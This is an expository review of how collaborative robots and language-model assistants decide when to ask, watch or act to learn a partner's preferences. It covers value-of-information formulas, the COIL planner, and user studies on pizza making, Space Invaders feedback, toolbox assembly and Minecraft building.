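No one measured these costs with real people, and the robot has to know the list of jobs beforehand. At the dinner table, it can count the cups. Using the costs from the first comparison, teaching the robot to carry a single cup would cost 130 in total, while having the partner carry it would cost 80, so the partner should carry it. With two identical cups, teaching is better because it costs 140, while having the partner carry both costs 160. If a demonstration costs 200, teaching is worthwhile only when there are at least four cups.

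## When is it worth interrupting the work to ask?

A robot is stacking plates while its partner is at the sink. It has no idea whether the partner wants the cups carried quickly or carefully, so asking about the cups would give it a lot of information. But the robot would stack the plates the same way whatever the answer. If the partner then carries the cups themselves, the robot will have interrupted them for nothing.

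Information gain measures how much the robot would learn about its partner's weights. To decide whether to interrupt, the robot also needs to know how much better it could act with the answer. The usual measure is the expected value of information:

value of asking = Σ_q P(q) max_a E[R(a) | q] − max_a E[R(a)]

Here a is an action the robot could take and q is an answer the partner could give. The last term is the reward the robot expects if it does what looks best now. The sum is the reward it expects if it hears the answer and then does what looks best. If it would do the same thing after every answer, the value is zero.

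In the earlier example, the quick carry is worth 0.78 to a hurried partner and 0.42 to a careful one, while the careful carry is worth 0.52 and 0.88 respectively. If the two kinds of partner are equally likely, the expected value is 0.60 for the quick carry and 0.70 for the careful one, so the robot carries the cup carefully. If the robot knew which kind of partner it had, the expected value would rise to 0.83, so a completely reliable answer is worth 0.13.

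| Chance that the partner is hurried | Chance that the answer is right | Information gain (bits) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 64% | 100% | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 88% | 0.10 | 0 |

The information gain from asking is highest when the robot's belief that its partner is hurried is 50%, but the value of asking is highest at 64%, where the two carries look equally good. In the last row, the answer "hurried" would raise that belief from 5% to only 28%. The robot would need to reach 64% to switch to the quick carry, so it carries the cup carefully whatever the partner says.

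Two such answers in a row would raise the belief to 74%, and the robot would switch. The pair of questions is therefore worth about 0.004, but either one alone is worth nothing, so a robot that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first.

A robot can sometimes help without knowing which goal its partner has in mind. Srinivasa, Bagnell and colleagues (2017) studied shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control the same movement. They object to systems that don't help until they can confidently predict the person's goal, since that may not happen until the person has nearly reached it. A robot can instead move towards several likely goals at once. If the partner wants one of two cups that stand side by side, the robot can start reaching towards both and decide between them once its gripper is close.

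### A rule for when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues give the robot a stopping rule. Each question Q has a cost c(Q), which could reflect the time it takes to answer or the number of similar questions the partner has already heard. The robot looks for the question with the largest

information gain − c(Q)

and stops asking if even that question scores below zero. The argument for stopping has three steps:

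1. The information from a list of questions is what the first one gives, plus what each later one adds.
2. Answers overlap, so a later question adds no more, on average, than it would give if the robot asked it now.
3. No question is worth its cost now, so the whole list must cost more than it gives.

This works for any list of questions the robot fixes in advance. It can fail when each question depends on the last answer, because some questions then become more useful, as in the earlier example about speed and route.

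Suppose a robot asks a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.5 bits of information from the answer. There is a 90% chance that its partner doesn't mind which shelf the cups go on, a 5% chance that they want the top one and a 5% chance that they want the bottom one. Asking whether the shelf matters would give 0.47 bits. Asking "top or bottom?" would give only 0.10 bits, because a partner who doesn't mind will answer at random. Both are below 0.5 bits, so the robot stops asking.

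But the robot could ask whether the shelf matters, and ask "top or bottom?" only if it does. The average penalty for asking is then 0.55 bits and the questions yield 0.57 bits, a net gain of 0.02. Looking one step ahead therefore misses questions that are worth asking only together, though the loss here is tiny. The loss grows when there is more to find out. With 32 possible places for the cups, the robot would need five follow-up questions to find the right one, and the same approach would have a net gain of 0.22 bits.

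A better question can also fix the problem. If the partner can answer "top", "bottom" or "I don't mind", one question gives all 0.57 bits, and under the rule the robot asks it.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with simulated people on four tasks. They assigned a lower cost to questions in which the two options differed much more in one feature than in the others, reasoning that such questions are easier to interpret. The robot stopped asking close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest, and it did about as well when every question had the same cost.

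However, the researchers set the overall penalty for asking by finding where the robot's accuracy levelled off in earlier simulations. The test therefore shows that the rule can stop the robot when it has little left to learn, but not that a person would want to answer that many questions. Someone also has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of the partner's time. And because the rule counts all information about the weights, whether or not it helps with the rest of the task, the robot may keep asking about cups when only plates are left on the table.

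### Asking, acting and waiting in one plan

The robot can avoid setting a price in bits if it treats a question as one more thing it could do next. In 2006, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described assistance as a single planning problem of this kind. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for planning when something important is hidden. It has these parts:

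- The state combines the state of the world with the person's goal. The assistant can see the world but not the goal.
- The assistant's actions include waiting, which lets the person take a turn.
- Each action has a cost, whoever takes it, and the assistant tries to keep the total low.
- After waiting, the assistant sees what the person did and updates its belief about the goal.

A question is an action that takes the person some effort and reveals something about the goal. The assistant should ask only if doing so gives a better overall result, counting that effort, than acting on its best guess or waiting to see what the person does.

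Fern and colleagues expected waiting to win in many tasks, because people's actions often reveal their goals quickly. They discussed questions but didn't test them. Since an exact solution is out of reach for all but the simplest tasks, their assistant used a shortcut and scored each action by

Σ_g P(g) × (expected cost of the action if the goal is g)

An assistant that scores actions as if all doubt about the goal will disappear after the next step never acts just to gather information, because it expects to learn the goal anyway.

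Twelve people tested the shortcut, and a cruder version of it, in two computer games. In one, people walked through a grid of rooms to fetch things while the assistant opened doors. They needed 45% to 49% of the minimum number of actions required without help. With an assistant that knew the goal, they would have needed 22%. In the other game, people cooked one of seven dishes, and the figure was about 60%. The assistant often waited because many of the recipes shared ingredients and the person had to put back anything it fetched by mistake.

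Waiting works well here because a person making a particular dish eventually has to pick up an ingredient that shows which dish it is. It works less well for preferences. In the doorway example, the robot learned nothing from watching, so asking may be the only way to find out. Fern and colleagues also assigned everyone a goal, because people in earlier trials had changed theirs halfway through.

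When questions are part of the plan, the robot can also postpone one until it needs the answer. Suppose asking about the cups now carries a penalty of 20, and there is a 40% chance that the partner will carry the cups themselves before the robot gets to them. If the penalty stays the same, waiting lowers the expected penalty to 12, because the robot will need to ask only 60% of the time. It may also learn something by watching in the meantime. But if the partner will have their hands in the sink by then, and interrupting them will carry a penalty of 35, the expected penalty of waiting is 21 and the robot should ask now. It should also ask early if the answer affects something it has to do early, such as fetching a tray.

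Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick (2021) give another reason to ask during the task. A robot meeting a new person can't always question them beforehand, and the person may not want it to. They propose weighing how much a question would annoy the person against how much it would help the robot choose between alternative plans. The robot has no reason to ask if the same plan is best for every partner it considers possible.

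### COIL and the cost of a plan

Vats and colleagues built this comparison into the robot described earlier that plans over a whole list of jobs. They call their planner COIL, short for Cost-Optimal Interactive Learning. It makes the problem manageable by treating it as a facility location problem, which planners normally use to decide where to build warehouses. Each warehouse costs something to open, each delivery costs something too, and the aim is to serve every customer as cheaply as possible:

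total cost = Σ (cost of each warehouse opened) + Σ (cost of serving each customer from the cheapest open warehouse)

In COIL, the jobs are the customers and there are three kinds of warehouse:

| Way of getting a job done | Cost to open | Jobs it can serve | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner does it | 80 | Only that one | 0 |
| The partner teaches the robot a new skill | 100 | That one and similar later ones | 10, plus expected penalties |
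| The robot uses a skill it already has | 0 | Similar ones | 10, plus expected penalties |

The penalties are 100 if the robot fails to carry out the skill safely and 100 if it puts the object in the wrong place. If the robot is 70% sure where a cup goes, moving the cup therefore carries an expected penalty of 30 for wrong placement.

Suppose the table holds three cups and a gravy boat, and the robot knows where everything goes but hasn't learned to move any of it. Teaching it to carry the cups costs 100 + 3 × 10 = 130, while having the partner carry them costs 240. For the gravy boat, teaching costs 110 and having the partner carry it costs 80. The best plan is to teach the robot to carry the cups and leave the gravy boat to the partner, for a total cost of 210.

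Real lists are longer, and finding the best plan can take too long. COIL uses a standard approximation that runs quickly and came close to the best plan in practice. In the worst case, its plan could cost three times as much as the best one, or more if the costs don't behave like distances.

### COIL's test for asking

Before each job, COIL checks whether the robot should ask where the partner wants the object:

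1. It works out the cost of the best plan under the robot's present belief.
2. For each answer the partner could give, it updates the belief about this object and similar later ones, and works out the best plan again.
3. It averages the costs of the new plans, giving more weight to more likely answers.
4. It has the robot ask if this average plus 20, the cost of the question, is no more than the cost of the present plan.

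Now suppose the robot thinks the cups are equally likely to go on either of two shelves. If it doesn't ask, each cup it moves carries an expected penalty of 50, so teaching it would cost 100 + 3 × 60 = 280, more than the 240 it would cost for the partner to carry all three. If the robot asks, the cost of the cups falls to 130, and the question adds 20, for a total of 150. This is 90 less than having the partner carry the cups, so the robot should ask.

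It may be just as unsure about the gravy boat, but it shouldn't ask, because it would leave that job to the partner whatever the answer.

The calculation is simpler once the robot knows how to move a cup. Let p be its confidence in the most likely shelf. For one cup, guessing adds an expected penalty of 100 × (1 − p), and asking adds 20. The robot should ask if it is less than 80% sure. If there are n similar cups and one answer covers them all, it should ask if

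100 × n × (1 − p) > 20

With five cups, this means asking whenever it is less than 96% sure.

These thresholds rely on two assumptions. One is that the robot would repeat a mistake with every cup. If the partner moved the first cup to the other shelf and the robot learned from that, the penalty for a wrong guess would be 100 however many cups there were, and the threshold would go back to 80%.

The other assumption is that the answer is certain to be right. Vats and colleagues' requests are not comparisons between two options. They let the person choose from every available option, and the robot treats the choice as final. This is reasonable for three or four bins, but less so for two ways of carrying a cup. If the robot asked a pairwise query and the partner gave the wrong answer 12% of the time, it would still expect a penalty of 12 per cup after asking. The thresholds would then be lower:

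| Similar cups | Ask below this confidence (answer always right) | Ask below this confidence (answer right 88% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 90% | 78% |
| 5 | 96% | 84% |
| 20 | 99% | 87% |

If the robot is already more than 88% sure, one unreliable answer can't change its decision, so a single question is never worth asking, however many cups remain.

### How COIL compared with a fixed threshold

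Vats and colleagues compared COIL with another planner. Like COIL, it decided which skills to learn and which jobs to leave to the person, but it asked about preferences whenever the robot was less than 80% sure, which is exactly the break-even point for one object. The table gives averages over 30 simulated lists of 15 objects in a grid world.

| Cost of a demonstration | Planner | Demonstrations | Jobs left to the person | Preference requests | Total cost |
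|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | COIL | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 631 |
| 50 | Fixed threshold | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 | 631 |
| 100 | COIL | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 840 |
| 100 | Fixed threshold | 4.2 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 893 |
| 200 | COIL | 0.4 | 13.2 | 0.5 | 1,158 |
| 200 | Fixed threshold | 2.3 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 1,200 |

When a demonstration costs 50, the totals are the same by coincidence. Teaching the robot, asking it where one object goes and having it do the job costs 50 + 20 + 10 = 80, the same as having the person do the job.

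When a demonstration costs 100, the two planners divide the work almost identically. The fixed-threshold planner makes 2.7 more requests, which at 20 each account for the whole difference of 53 in total cost. These requests are unnecessary because the planner asks where objects go and then leaves them to the person, who already knew.

When a demonstration costs 200, COIL's lead over the fixed-threshold planner is not statistically significant, and COIL seems to ask too little. The fixed-threshold planner taught the robot to handle 2.3 kinds of object but asked questions about 6.9 kinds. If it had asked only about the kinds it taught, its total cost would have been about 1,109, lower than COIL's.

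Both planners also ran on a real arm that sorted objects from a conveyor belt into three boxes. Some objects, such as mugs, had two possible grasps. Each run had 20 objects, and one kind turned up much more often than the others. This time, the penalty for a job done by the person was 50.

| Planner | Demonstrations | Jobs left to the person | Preference requests | Jobs done by the robot | Total cost |
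|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 1 | 12.25 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 870 |
| Fixed threshold | 2 | 9.75 | 14 | 8.25 | 1,075 |

COIL's cost was 19% lower than the other planner's. The other planner made 12.5 more requests, which added 250 to its cost, more than the entire difference between the two. Most of the answers were of no use, because at these costs a kind of object has to appear at least four times before it is worth teaching the robot to handle it.

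These averages come from four runs. In a fifth, the robot failed to learn how to pick up a white mug, possibly because its shiny surface interfered with the camera. COIL estimates how likely teaching is to succeed, so it lowered that estimate after the failure and assigned all the mugs to the person. The other planner kept requesting the same demonstration. In a simulation where the mugs were too wide for the gripper, adjusting the estimate in this way reduced the average cost from 1,940 to 1,722.

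Vats and colleagues assumed values for all the costs, and in the conveyor task a trained program gave the demonstrations instead of a person. So nobody has shown that a person would rather do two or three extra jobs than answer a dozen extra requests. A fixed cost of 20 per request may well be too low by the fourteenth. If each request cost 2 more than the one before, the 14 would cost 462 instead of 280. The cost should probably also depend on whether a request changes the topic, since Racca and colleagues found that jumping between topics makes questions harder to answer.

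### Asking at the moment of decision

COIL decides before each job whether to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), the robot considers whether to ask at every step while it is acting. In the paper's main example, a car on a busy highway comes up behind a slower one. An aggressive driver would change lanes and overtake, and a cautious one would slow down. The car can ask its passenger which they prefer, and it uses the answer immediately.

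Before the drive, the researchers trained the car on many different preferences about speed, lanes and following distance. During the drive, the car keeps a probability distribution over these preferences and calculates the value of asking about each pair of possible next moves. It uses the formula from the start of this section, scoring each move by the total reward expected to follow. If the best question's value is above a threshold, the car asks it.

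Twenty-two online participants stated their preferred speed and lane, then answered the car's questions over five simulated drives with each of three methods for deciding when to ask. With the first, the car asked when the value of asking was high; with the second, when it was very uncertain how well its best move would turn out; and with the third, at random times.

| When the car asked | Questions | Immediate repeats | "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | Difference from preferred speed |
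|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer was valuable | 8.2 | 0 | 5.3 | 7.9% |
| When it was uncertain | 10.3 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 14.7% |
| At random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 11.3% |

The speed figures cover only the people who cared more about speed than about their lane. Most of the questions based on uncertainty repeated the one before, which suggests that the answers weren't resolving the car's uncertainty. People rated the timing of the valuable questions significantly better than that of either alternative. They also thought the car drove significantly better with the valuable questions than with random ones, but not significantly better than with those based on uncertainty.

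In a simulated maze, a robot that asked when it was uncertain did worse than one that asked at random. It often had no idea where its goal was, but it could reach any of the possible goals, so its next move hardly mattered. Myers and colleagues suggest that it therefore asked in the wrong places and did not ask at the turns where an answer would have helped.

The method looks only one question ahead. It scores moves as if the robot will know its partner's objective from then on, which is too optimistic, but it also ignores the questions the robot could ask later, which is too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors partly cancel out, because the robot will probably ask when it reaches the point where it had been too optimistic.

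It also assumes people answer instantly. In one of the earlier studies, people took an average of seven seconds to compare two clips, and a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 175 metres in that time. The researchers suggest predicting which questions will matter a few steps ahead, so that people have time to reply. A robot holding a cup could stop, but its partner would then have to wait for it as well as answer. The threshold doesn't account for either burden. The researchers set it by trying different values until the car asked roughly as many questions as they wanted.

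### Simple rules and unreliable advice

Calculating the value of every question takes a lot of computation and a good model of the task. In *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, Avraham and Mirsky (2024) tested three simpler rules for when to ask, using a simulated lunar lander. One program chose which engine to fire, and a second, still learning, decided whether to supply the fuel. The learner could ask for the best action at any of the 200 steps in a landing.

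| When the learner asked | Questions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 34% |
| When it was less than 95% confident in its own choice | 20 | 24% |
| When it expected an answer to reduce its uncertainty enough | 18 | 27% |
| When trial and error had taught it that asking paid off | 190 | 29% |
| Always | 200 | 0% |

About 20 questions reduced failures noticeably, but far less than 200 did. Avraham and Mirsky describe the results as very similar to always asking, which is true of the total reward. But the reward was just as high when the learner never asked, so it is a poor measure of the value of questions. The failure rates also varied widely between runs.

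The trial-and-error rule did much better on a puzzle where the learner had to accept one failed step to succeed afterwards, although it looks wasteful here. It failed only 8% of the time, compared with about 52% for the two simpler rules. Those rules are based only on the present step, so they gave the learner no reason to ask about a move that would help later.

Avraham and Mirsky also tried an adviser whose advice was best for its own part of the system but not necessarily for the whole. On the same puzzle, a learner that always followed this adviser failed 99% of the time, compared with 49% when it never asked. In all these tests the adviser was a program that named an action instead of comparing two, but a human partner can give the same sort of bad advice. Someone might tell the robot to take the doorway because they would fit through it themselves, even though the tray the robot is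 carrying won't.

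## What happens when watching and asking are tested in a shared task?

In most of the studies so far, people either taught a robot or worked on a task, but the 21 people who made pizzas with Candon and colleagues' robot did both at once. The robot arm fetched ingredients and the person put them on the pizza. The robot knew which ingredients each pizza needed, but not what order the person wanted them in (cheese before sauce, for example) or how many they wanted on the counter at a time. The person could press one of two lighted buttons at any time to mark the robot's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. The robot could learn from the buttons, the person's own work, or both.

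### One set of weights for two workers

Fetching cheese and spreading it are different jobs, so they have different features, φ_R for the robot's actions and φ_H for the partner's. Candon and colleagues score both with the same weights:

R_pref = w · φ_R(robot's action) + w · φ_H(partner's action)

A partner with a high weight on "cheese before sauce" prefers to spread the cheese first and to receive it first. When the robot sees them reach for the cheese, it learns what to fetch next time.

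Suppose cheese, sauce and olives are all on the counter, and the robot thinks its partner is equally likely to want cheese first or sauce first. The preferred ingredient is worth 2 points, the others are worth nothing, and β is 1. If the partner picks up the cheese, the robot becomes 88% sure that they want it first.

The robot interprets the "acceptable" button in the same way, as the partner choosing the robot's action over everything else it could have done. "Unacceptable" means only that another action would have been better. If the robot fetches the sauce and the partner rejects it, the robot becomes 81% sure that the partner wants cheese first. If it fetches the olives and the partner rejects them, it learns nothing, because neither kind of partner wanted olives first.

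The partner can only choose from what the robot has already brought. If only the sauce is on the counter, someone who wants cheese first can send the sauce back but can't show their preference by picking up the cheese.

A person who spreads the cheese first also needs it fetched first, so sharing the weights is safer here than it would be for carrying cups.

### A hundred simulated partners

Candon and colleagues first simulated 100 partners who made ten pizzas each. These partners pressed the correct button after every robot action. The table gives the average distance between the learned and true weights, along with the results for the 21 people, who made three pizzas each.

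| What the robot learned from | Error in simulation | Error with people | Conflicting robot actions with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons and the partner's work | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36% |
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 47% |
| The partner's work only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33% |

In simulation, using both sources was significantly better than using either one alone. The buttons and the partner's work look equally useful partly because of how the researchers set β. They averaged over runs in which β was 0.1, 1 or 10, and the robot used the same value for both sources. When β was 0.1, the robot treated flawless button presses as almost random, and its error with buttons alone was 0.44. Judging by the published averages, the error without those runs would be about 0.16 for buttons and 0.22 for observation, so perfect feedback on every action taught the robot more than watching did. With both sources,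 the error was 0.08 or 0.09.

The researchers also tested the effect of the robot assuming a wrong β. The partner's real β was 1 or 10, and the robot assumed either the right value or the other one. A wrong β for the partner's work significantly increased the error, especially when the partner was erratic and the robot assumed they were careful. This matches the earlier simulations with comparisons and demonstrations. A wrong β for the buttons mattered less, raising the average error from 0.10 to 0.12.

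### Twenty-one real partners

The 21 people, 16 of them students, each chose a preference from a list and talked through some examples with the experimenter. They then made a practice pizza and three test pizzas. A small tabletop robot occasionally reminded them to use the buttons. Candon and colleagues ran the learning on the recorded data afterwards, and used the practice pizza to estimate each person's β for the buttons and for their own work.

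The main test comparing the three errors was not significant (p = 0.07). The error with buttons alone was significantly above the overall average (p = 0.037), but the researchers didn't compare the conditions in pairs, and they advise caution.

The figures give some reason to think that watching adds to what the buttons provide, but much less reason to think that the buttons add to watching. The error was 0.062 lower with both sources than with watching alone, a difference of less than one standard error as calculated from the published statistics. The share of conflicting actions was slightly higher with both sources than with watching alone.

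That share comes from a simulation in which Candon and colleagues had a robot act on the learned weights and counted how many of its actions differed from the best ones for that person. During the real sessions, the robot's actions depended only on which ingredients the pizza needed. No participant worked with a robot that was improving, or with one that had learned the wrong preferences.

The robot also never asked the person to compare behaviours. The person could press a button to approve or disapprove of what the robot did, or ignore the buttons. The study therefore compares observation with voluntary feedback, and can't show how well observation would do against preference queries.

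### Do people keep giving feedback?

A robot that relies on buttons for feedback needs its partner to keep pressing them. In *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had 71 people play the video game Space Invaders as teammates of a small humanoid robot, in six rounds of about a minute and a half each. People steered and fired with one hand, and pressed two other keys for "good job" and "bad job".

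Participants gave about eight feedback signals a minute on average, but the median was four, and some gave none. The robot reminded them to give feedback once in the third round and once in the fourth. In the ten seconds after each reminder, the rate was 19.8 signals a minute in the third round and 14.2 in the fourth, a statistically significant fall. The evidence for a decline over the whole session is weaker, because the rate differed significantly across rounds overall but not between any two rounds.

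The clearest finding is that a repeated reminder worked less well than the first. The researchers had told people that the robot wouldn't change its behaviour during the session, which may have given them less reason to make an effort.

Timing made a larger difference. People gave 22 signals a minute when the reminder came just before the robot tried something new, and 12 when it came afterwards. Asking for feedback to make "us" a better team, instead of to make the robot a better player, didn't get people to give more of it, but it did make them like the robot's behaviour more and feel that their feedback was more helpful.

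About 84% of the signals were positive, and 30% of participants said they sometimes gave feedback at random. The simulated pizza makers, who judged every action correctly, are a poor model of these players.

### Which jobs does the partner want to do?

A partner may also care about who does what. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, give the example of someone unloading a dishwasher who doesn't trust the robot with glass. The team's reward has three parts:

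R = R_task + R_robot + R_human

R_task rewards getting the dishes out, R_robot reflects what the robot can handle safely, and R_human reflects which jobs the person prefers. The robot knows the first two and infers the third from what the person picks up. Unlike Candon and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues don't apply the person's weights to the robot's actions. This avoids assuming that people want the robot to behave as they do, but the robot then can't learn how they want it to carry a plate.

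The robot interprets a person's action by assuming that the person expects the robot to respond in the best possible way. If someone takes one end of a heavy tray, they presumably expect the robot to take the other.

The robot can also act to learn more. In the paper's example, three bowls and a cup are left. The robot scores 7 for handling the cup and 4 for each bowl. The person scores either 10 for the cup and 4 for a bowl, or the reverse. If the robot takes the cup, the person can only take a bowl, which reveals nothing. Starting with a bowl lets the person choose between the cup and another bowl, and that choice can reveal which they prefer.

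Suppose the person prefers the cup. Leaving aside the reward for finishing the task, the team scores 7 + 3 × 4 = 19 if the robot takes it and 10 + 3 × 4 = 22 if the person does. If the person prefers bowls, starting with a bowl doesn't lower the score, because the robot can take the cup on its next turn. The basic version of the robot doesn't account for this, because it averages over both kinds of partner and plans as if it will never find out which one it has. The other version adds a bonus for actions that would give the person a more revealing choice next, and drops the bonus once its leading guesses all predict the same human action.

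Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on 100 simulated teams that cleared fragile and heavy objects over six rounds. The bonus reduced reward early on and brought no significant improvement. It helped in a second simulated game, where one player had to act as bait while the other shot at an enemy ship. By waiting a turn instead of immediately taking the bait role, the robot left its partner free to choose that role and could see which one the partner wanted.

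Five people then tried the clearing task on a screen, for three rounds with each of four robots.

| How the robot learned | Share of the best possible reward in round three |
|---|---|
| From the person's choices, with the bonus | 86% |
| From the person's choices, without the bonus | 72% |
| As above, but assuming the person was deliberately teaching | 48% |
| By fitting a single reward to the whole team's behaviour | 62% |

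Five people are too few to rank the methods, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. But the low score in the third row fits Merker and colleagues' finding that people often don't know what the robot needs to be taught.

### Corrections while building a toolbox

Waiting for a choice that reveals the partner's preferences takes no effort from the partner, but the robot may have to act before one comes. Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes (2017), in *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, had the robot check its next action with the person before taking it. The robot brought the five pieces of a toolbox and held them steady while the person screwed them together. A person might, for example, want each piece as late as possible to keep the bench clear.

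The robot starts with a score for every possible decision, based on the task alone, and adds a learned adjustment for the person's preferences. It can act and let the person correct it, or propose an action and wait for an answer. If the person rejects the proposal, they say what the robot should do instead. The robot records these answers and what the person chose to do, then updates the adjustment after each assembly.

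In simulation, the robot made almost no mistakes after about ten toolboxes. Corrections fell sooner when the robot proposed actions before taking them. With the toolbox, one unwanted action tended to lead to situations where the robot could make further mistakes, and rejecting a proposal prevented this.

Munzer and colleagues also simulated a partner who let 40% of the robot's mistakes pass in a block-stacking task. The robot still learned the preference, even though it recorded each of these mistakes as correct. But from about the fifth round, it needed more corrections per round than with a partner who always corrected it. A busy person who lets mistakes pass may therefore have to make more corrections later.

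They then tried the method with one person and a real two-armed robot. The robot proposed an action only when it was unsure, and otherwise acted without asking. To judge how sure it was, it trained 25 models on different random samples of its data and used them to estimate how far an action might be from the best choice. The person corrected it 19 times on the first toolbox and 5 times on the fourth, even though the fourth began with one piece already on the bench. The robot also consulted the person less often.

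A test with one person following a set assembly plan can show that the method works on a real robot, but not how well it would work for other people. The falling number of corrections is also ambiguous, because the Space Invaders players responded less to the second reminder even though their robot wasn't learning. When the robot proposes an action and waits, it can at least tell approval from silence.

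### Observation alone and comparisons alone

Two other studies had people work with a robot that adapted during the session. The first, *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024), used only observation. Each of 24 people worked with a robot arm to carry a clothes hanger between three hooks, and chose the order in which to move it across, lower it and turn it. The robot didn't know this order or which hook the person was heading for.

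The robot updated its model after each of nine trips, which took between two and a half and four minutes in total. When it was unsure, it usually let the person lead. Each person also worked with a robot that copied whatever they had done last time from the same hook. People found the learning robot significantly easier to work with (p = 0.006) and felt that it understood their preferences better (p = 0.035). The copying robot took more correct actions than the learning robot only on the third trip, which repeated the first. The learning robot didn't reduce the force people had to use, and their ratings of physical demand and effort didn't differ significantly between the two robots.

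Observation can therefore be useful within minutes, without any questions. But two partners holding the same hanger have to move it the same way, unlike partners carrying separate cups.

In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives*, Cella, Ristic and colleagues (2026) used only comparisons. Fifteen people each sprayed a curved panel of about a square metre while a robot held it and turned it to follow their hand. Three settings controlled how long the movement took, how quickly the robot reacted and how much it amplified the hand's rotation. After each of 15 runs, the person said whether it was better than, worse than or as good as the best run so far, and an algorithm then chose new settings.

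These people compared what it was like to work with the robot, which a pair of clips can't show. The settled durations ranged from about 14 to 50 seconds, and people's ratings of comfort and assistance rose towards the maximum. Every new option required a complete painting run, and each session took about an hour, including setup and cleaning.

Cella and colleagues compared the final settings with a robot that held the panel still, and found that sideways hand movement fell by 29% to 73%. This shows that a moving panel helps, but a robot with untuned settings might have achieved much of the same reduction. Everyone also painted with the still robot first, so they had more practice by the time they used the final settings. The study had no robot that learned by watching, although such a robot could probably have estimated each person's pace from how fast they painted.

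### What a direct test would need

No published study seems to have tested pairwise queries against observation while both the person and the robot were working, although one may exist. The painting study comes closest but has no observation condition, while the pizza study includes observation but no pairwise comparisons. In Vats and colleagues' conveyor experiment, the robot asked about preferences, but a program rather than a person gave the demonstrations.

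A direct test could compare robots whose partners are clearing the dinner table. One robot would learn only by watching. A second would also watch, but would sometimes show its partner two ways of carrying a cup and ask which was better. This comparison is realistic because a robot can always watch while its partner works. A third robot that learned only from answers would show how much the queries contribute by themselves.

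The preferences chosen for the test could determine whether watching or asking does better. If the robot only had to learn whether plates go before cups, it could find out by watching its partner work, and the questions would seem like a nuisance. If it only had to learn how fast its gripper should move, watching could mislead it. The test should include both kinds of preference, and the researchers should report the results for each separately.

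The robot should use what it learns immediately, so that a wrong guess leads to a spill that a good question would have prevented. The researchers would need to time the whole job, including the answers. At the answering times reported earlier, ten comparisons could add from one minute to more than seven. The researchers should also count the partner's mistakes, because someone who looks up to answer may drop a plate.

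The researchers could measure accuracy by assigning people preferences for part of the session. For the rest, people could keep their own preferences, then work with each trained robot again without knowing which was which, and choose one.

The test would also need more people than most of these studies had. If every participant tries every robot and the errors vary as much as they did in the pizza study, about 30 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between both sources and buttons alone. Detecting the smaller gap between both sources and observation alone would require about 190 people.

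## Do the same trade-offs hold for software assistants?

A few days before the dinner, the partner plans it with a language-model assistant, a program that writes and edits text or code on request. The two share a document with the menu, the shopping list and the invitation. The assistant can learn by observation, from the partner's edits to its drafts or from invitations the partner wrote in other years. The partner can give a demonstration by pasting in an old invitation and asking for one like it. The assistant can also make a preference query by writing a chatty version and a formal one and asking which is better.

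With a robot arm, the clearest advantage of comparisons was that they took less physical effort than demonstrations. That advantage mostly disappears with a software assistant, because a user can demonstrate what they want by pasting in a text, which takes hardly any effort.

An assistant can also write two drafts in seconds, but the partner still has to read them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that people spent an average of 55 to 81 seconds reviewing a plan of about 200 words, so comparing two such plans could take two minutes or more. It is often quicker to ask in words about the one point that differs, such as whether guests should bring a dish, though words work less well for showing how far a cup tilts.

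The assistant also starts with strong expectations. It has learned from many invitations, so it can guess that this one needs a date and an address. In *MAPLE*, Mahmud and colleagues used such guesses to give their route planner a starting belief. With these guesses, an assistant needs to ask fewer questions when its partner wants what most people want, but a partner with unusual wishes may have to correct a confident guess.

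Some of these expectations come from other people's comparisons. Before releasing a model, developers commonly pay annotators to choose between pairs of replies, then train the model to produce the kind the annotators prefer. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, changes how the model responds to everyone. A preference query during a task instead goes to one partner, who needs the result, and the answer is evidence about that partner. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that training on ratings of single replies can make a model less likely to ask such questions.

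### Watching someone build a house

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant learns about the house only by observation and cannot ask questions. Only the partner can see the transparent blueprint of the house. A neural network uses everything both players have done so far to estimate which type of block belongs in each position and what the partner will do next. During training, the assistant uses these estimates to try out possible sequences of actions before choosing one. The researchers call this method AssistanceZero.

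The assistant needed a realistic partner to practise with. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people, trained a network to imitate them, and added some planning so that the simulated builder worked about as fast as a person.

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer block placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone. The imitating assistant saved even the simulated builder only 4 of 245 placements and removals.

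Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When the assistant had built the walls too high and the partner broke a block or two, it removed the remaining extra blocks. The blocks the partner broke had to be removed anyway, so teaching the assistant this way took no extra effort.

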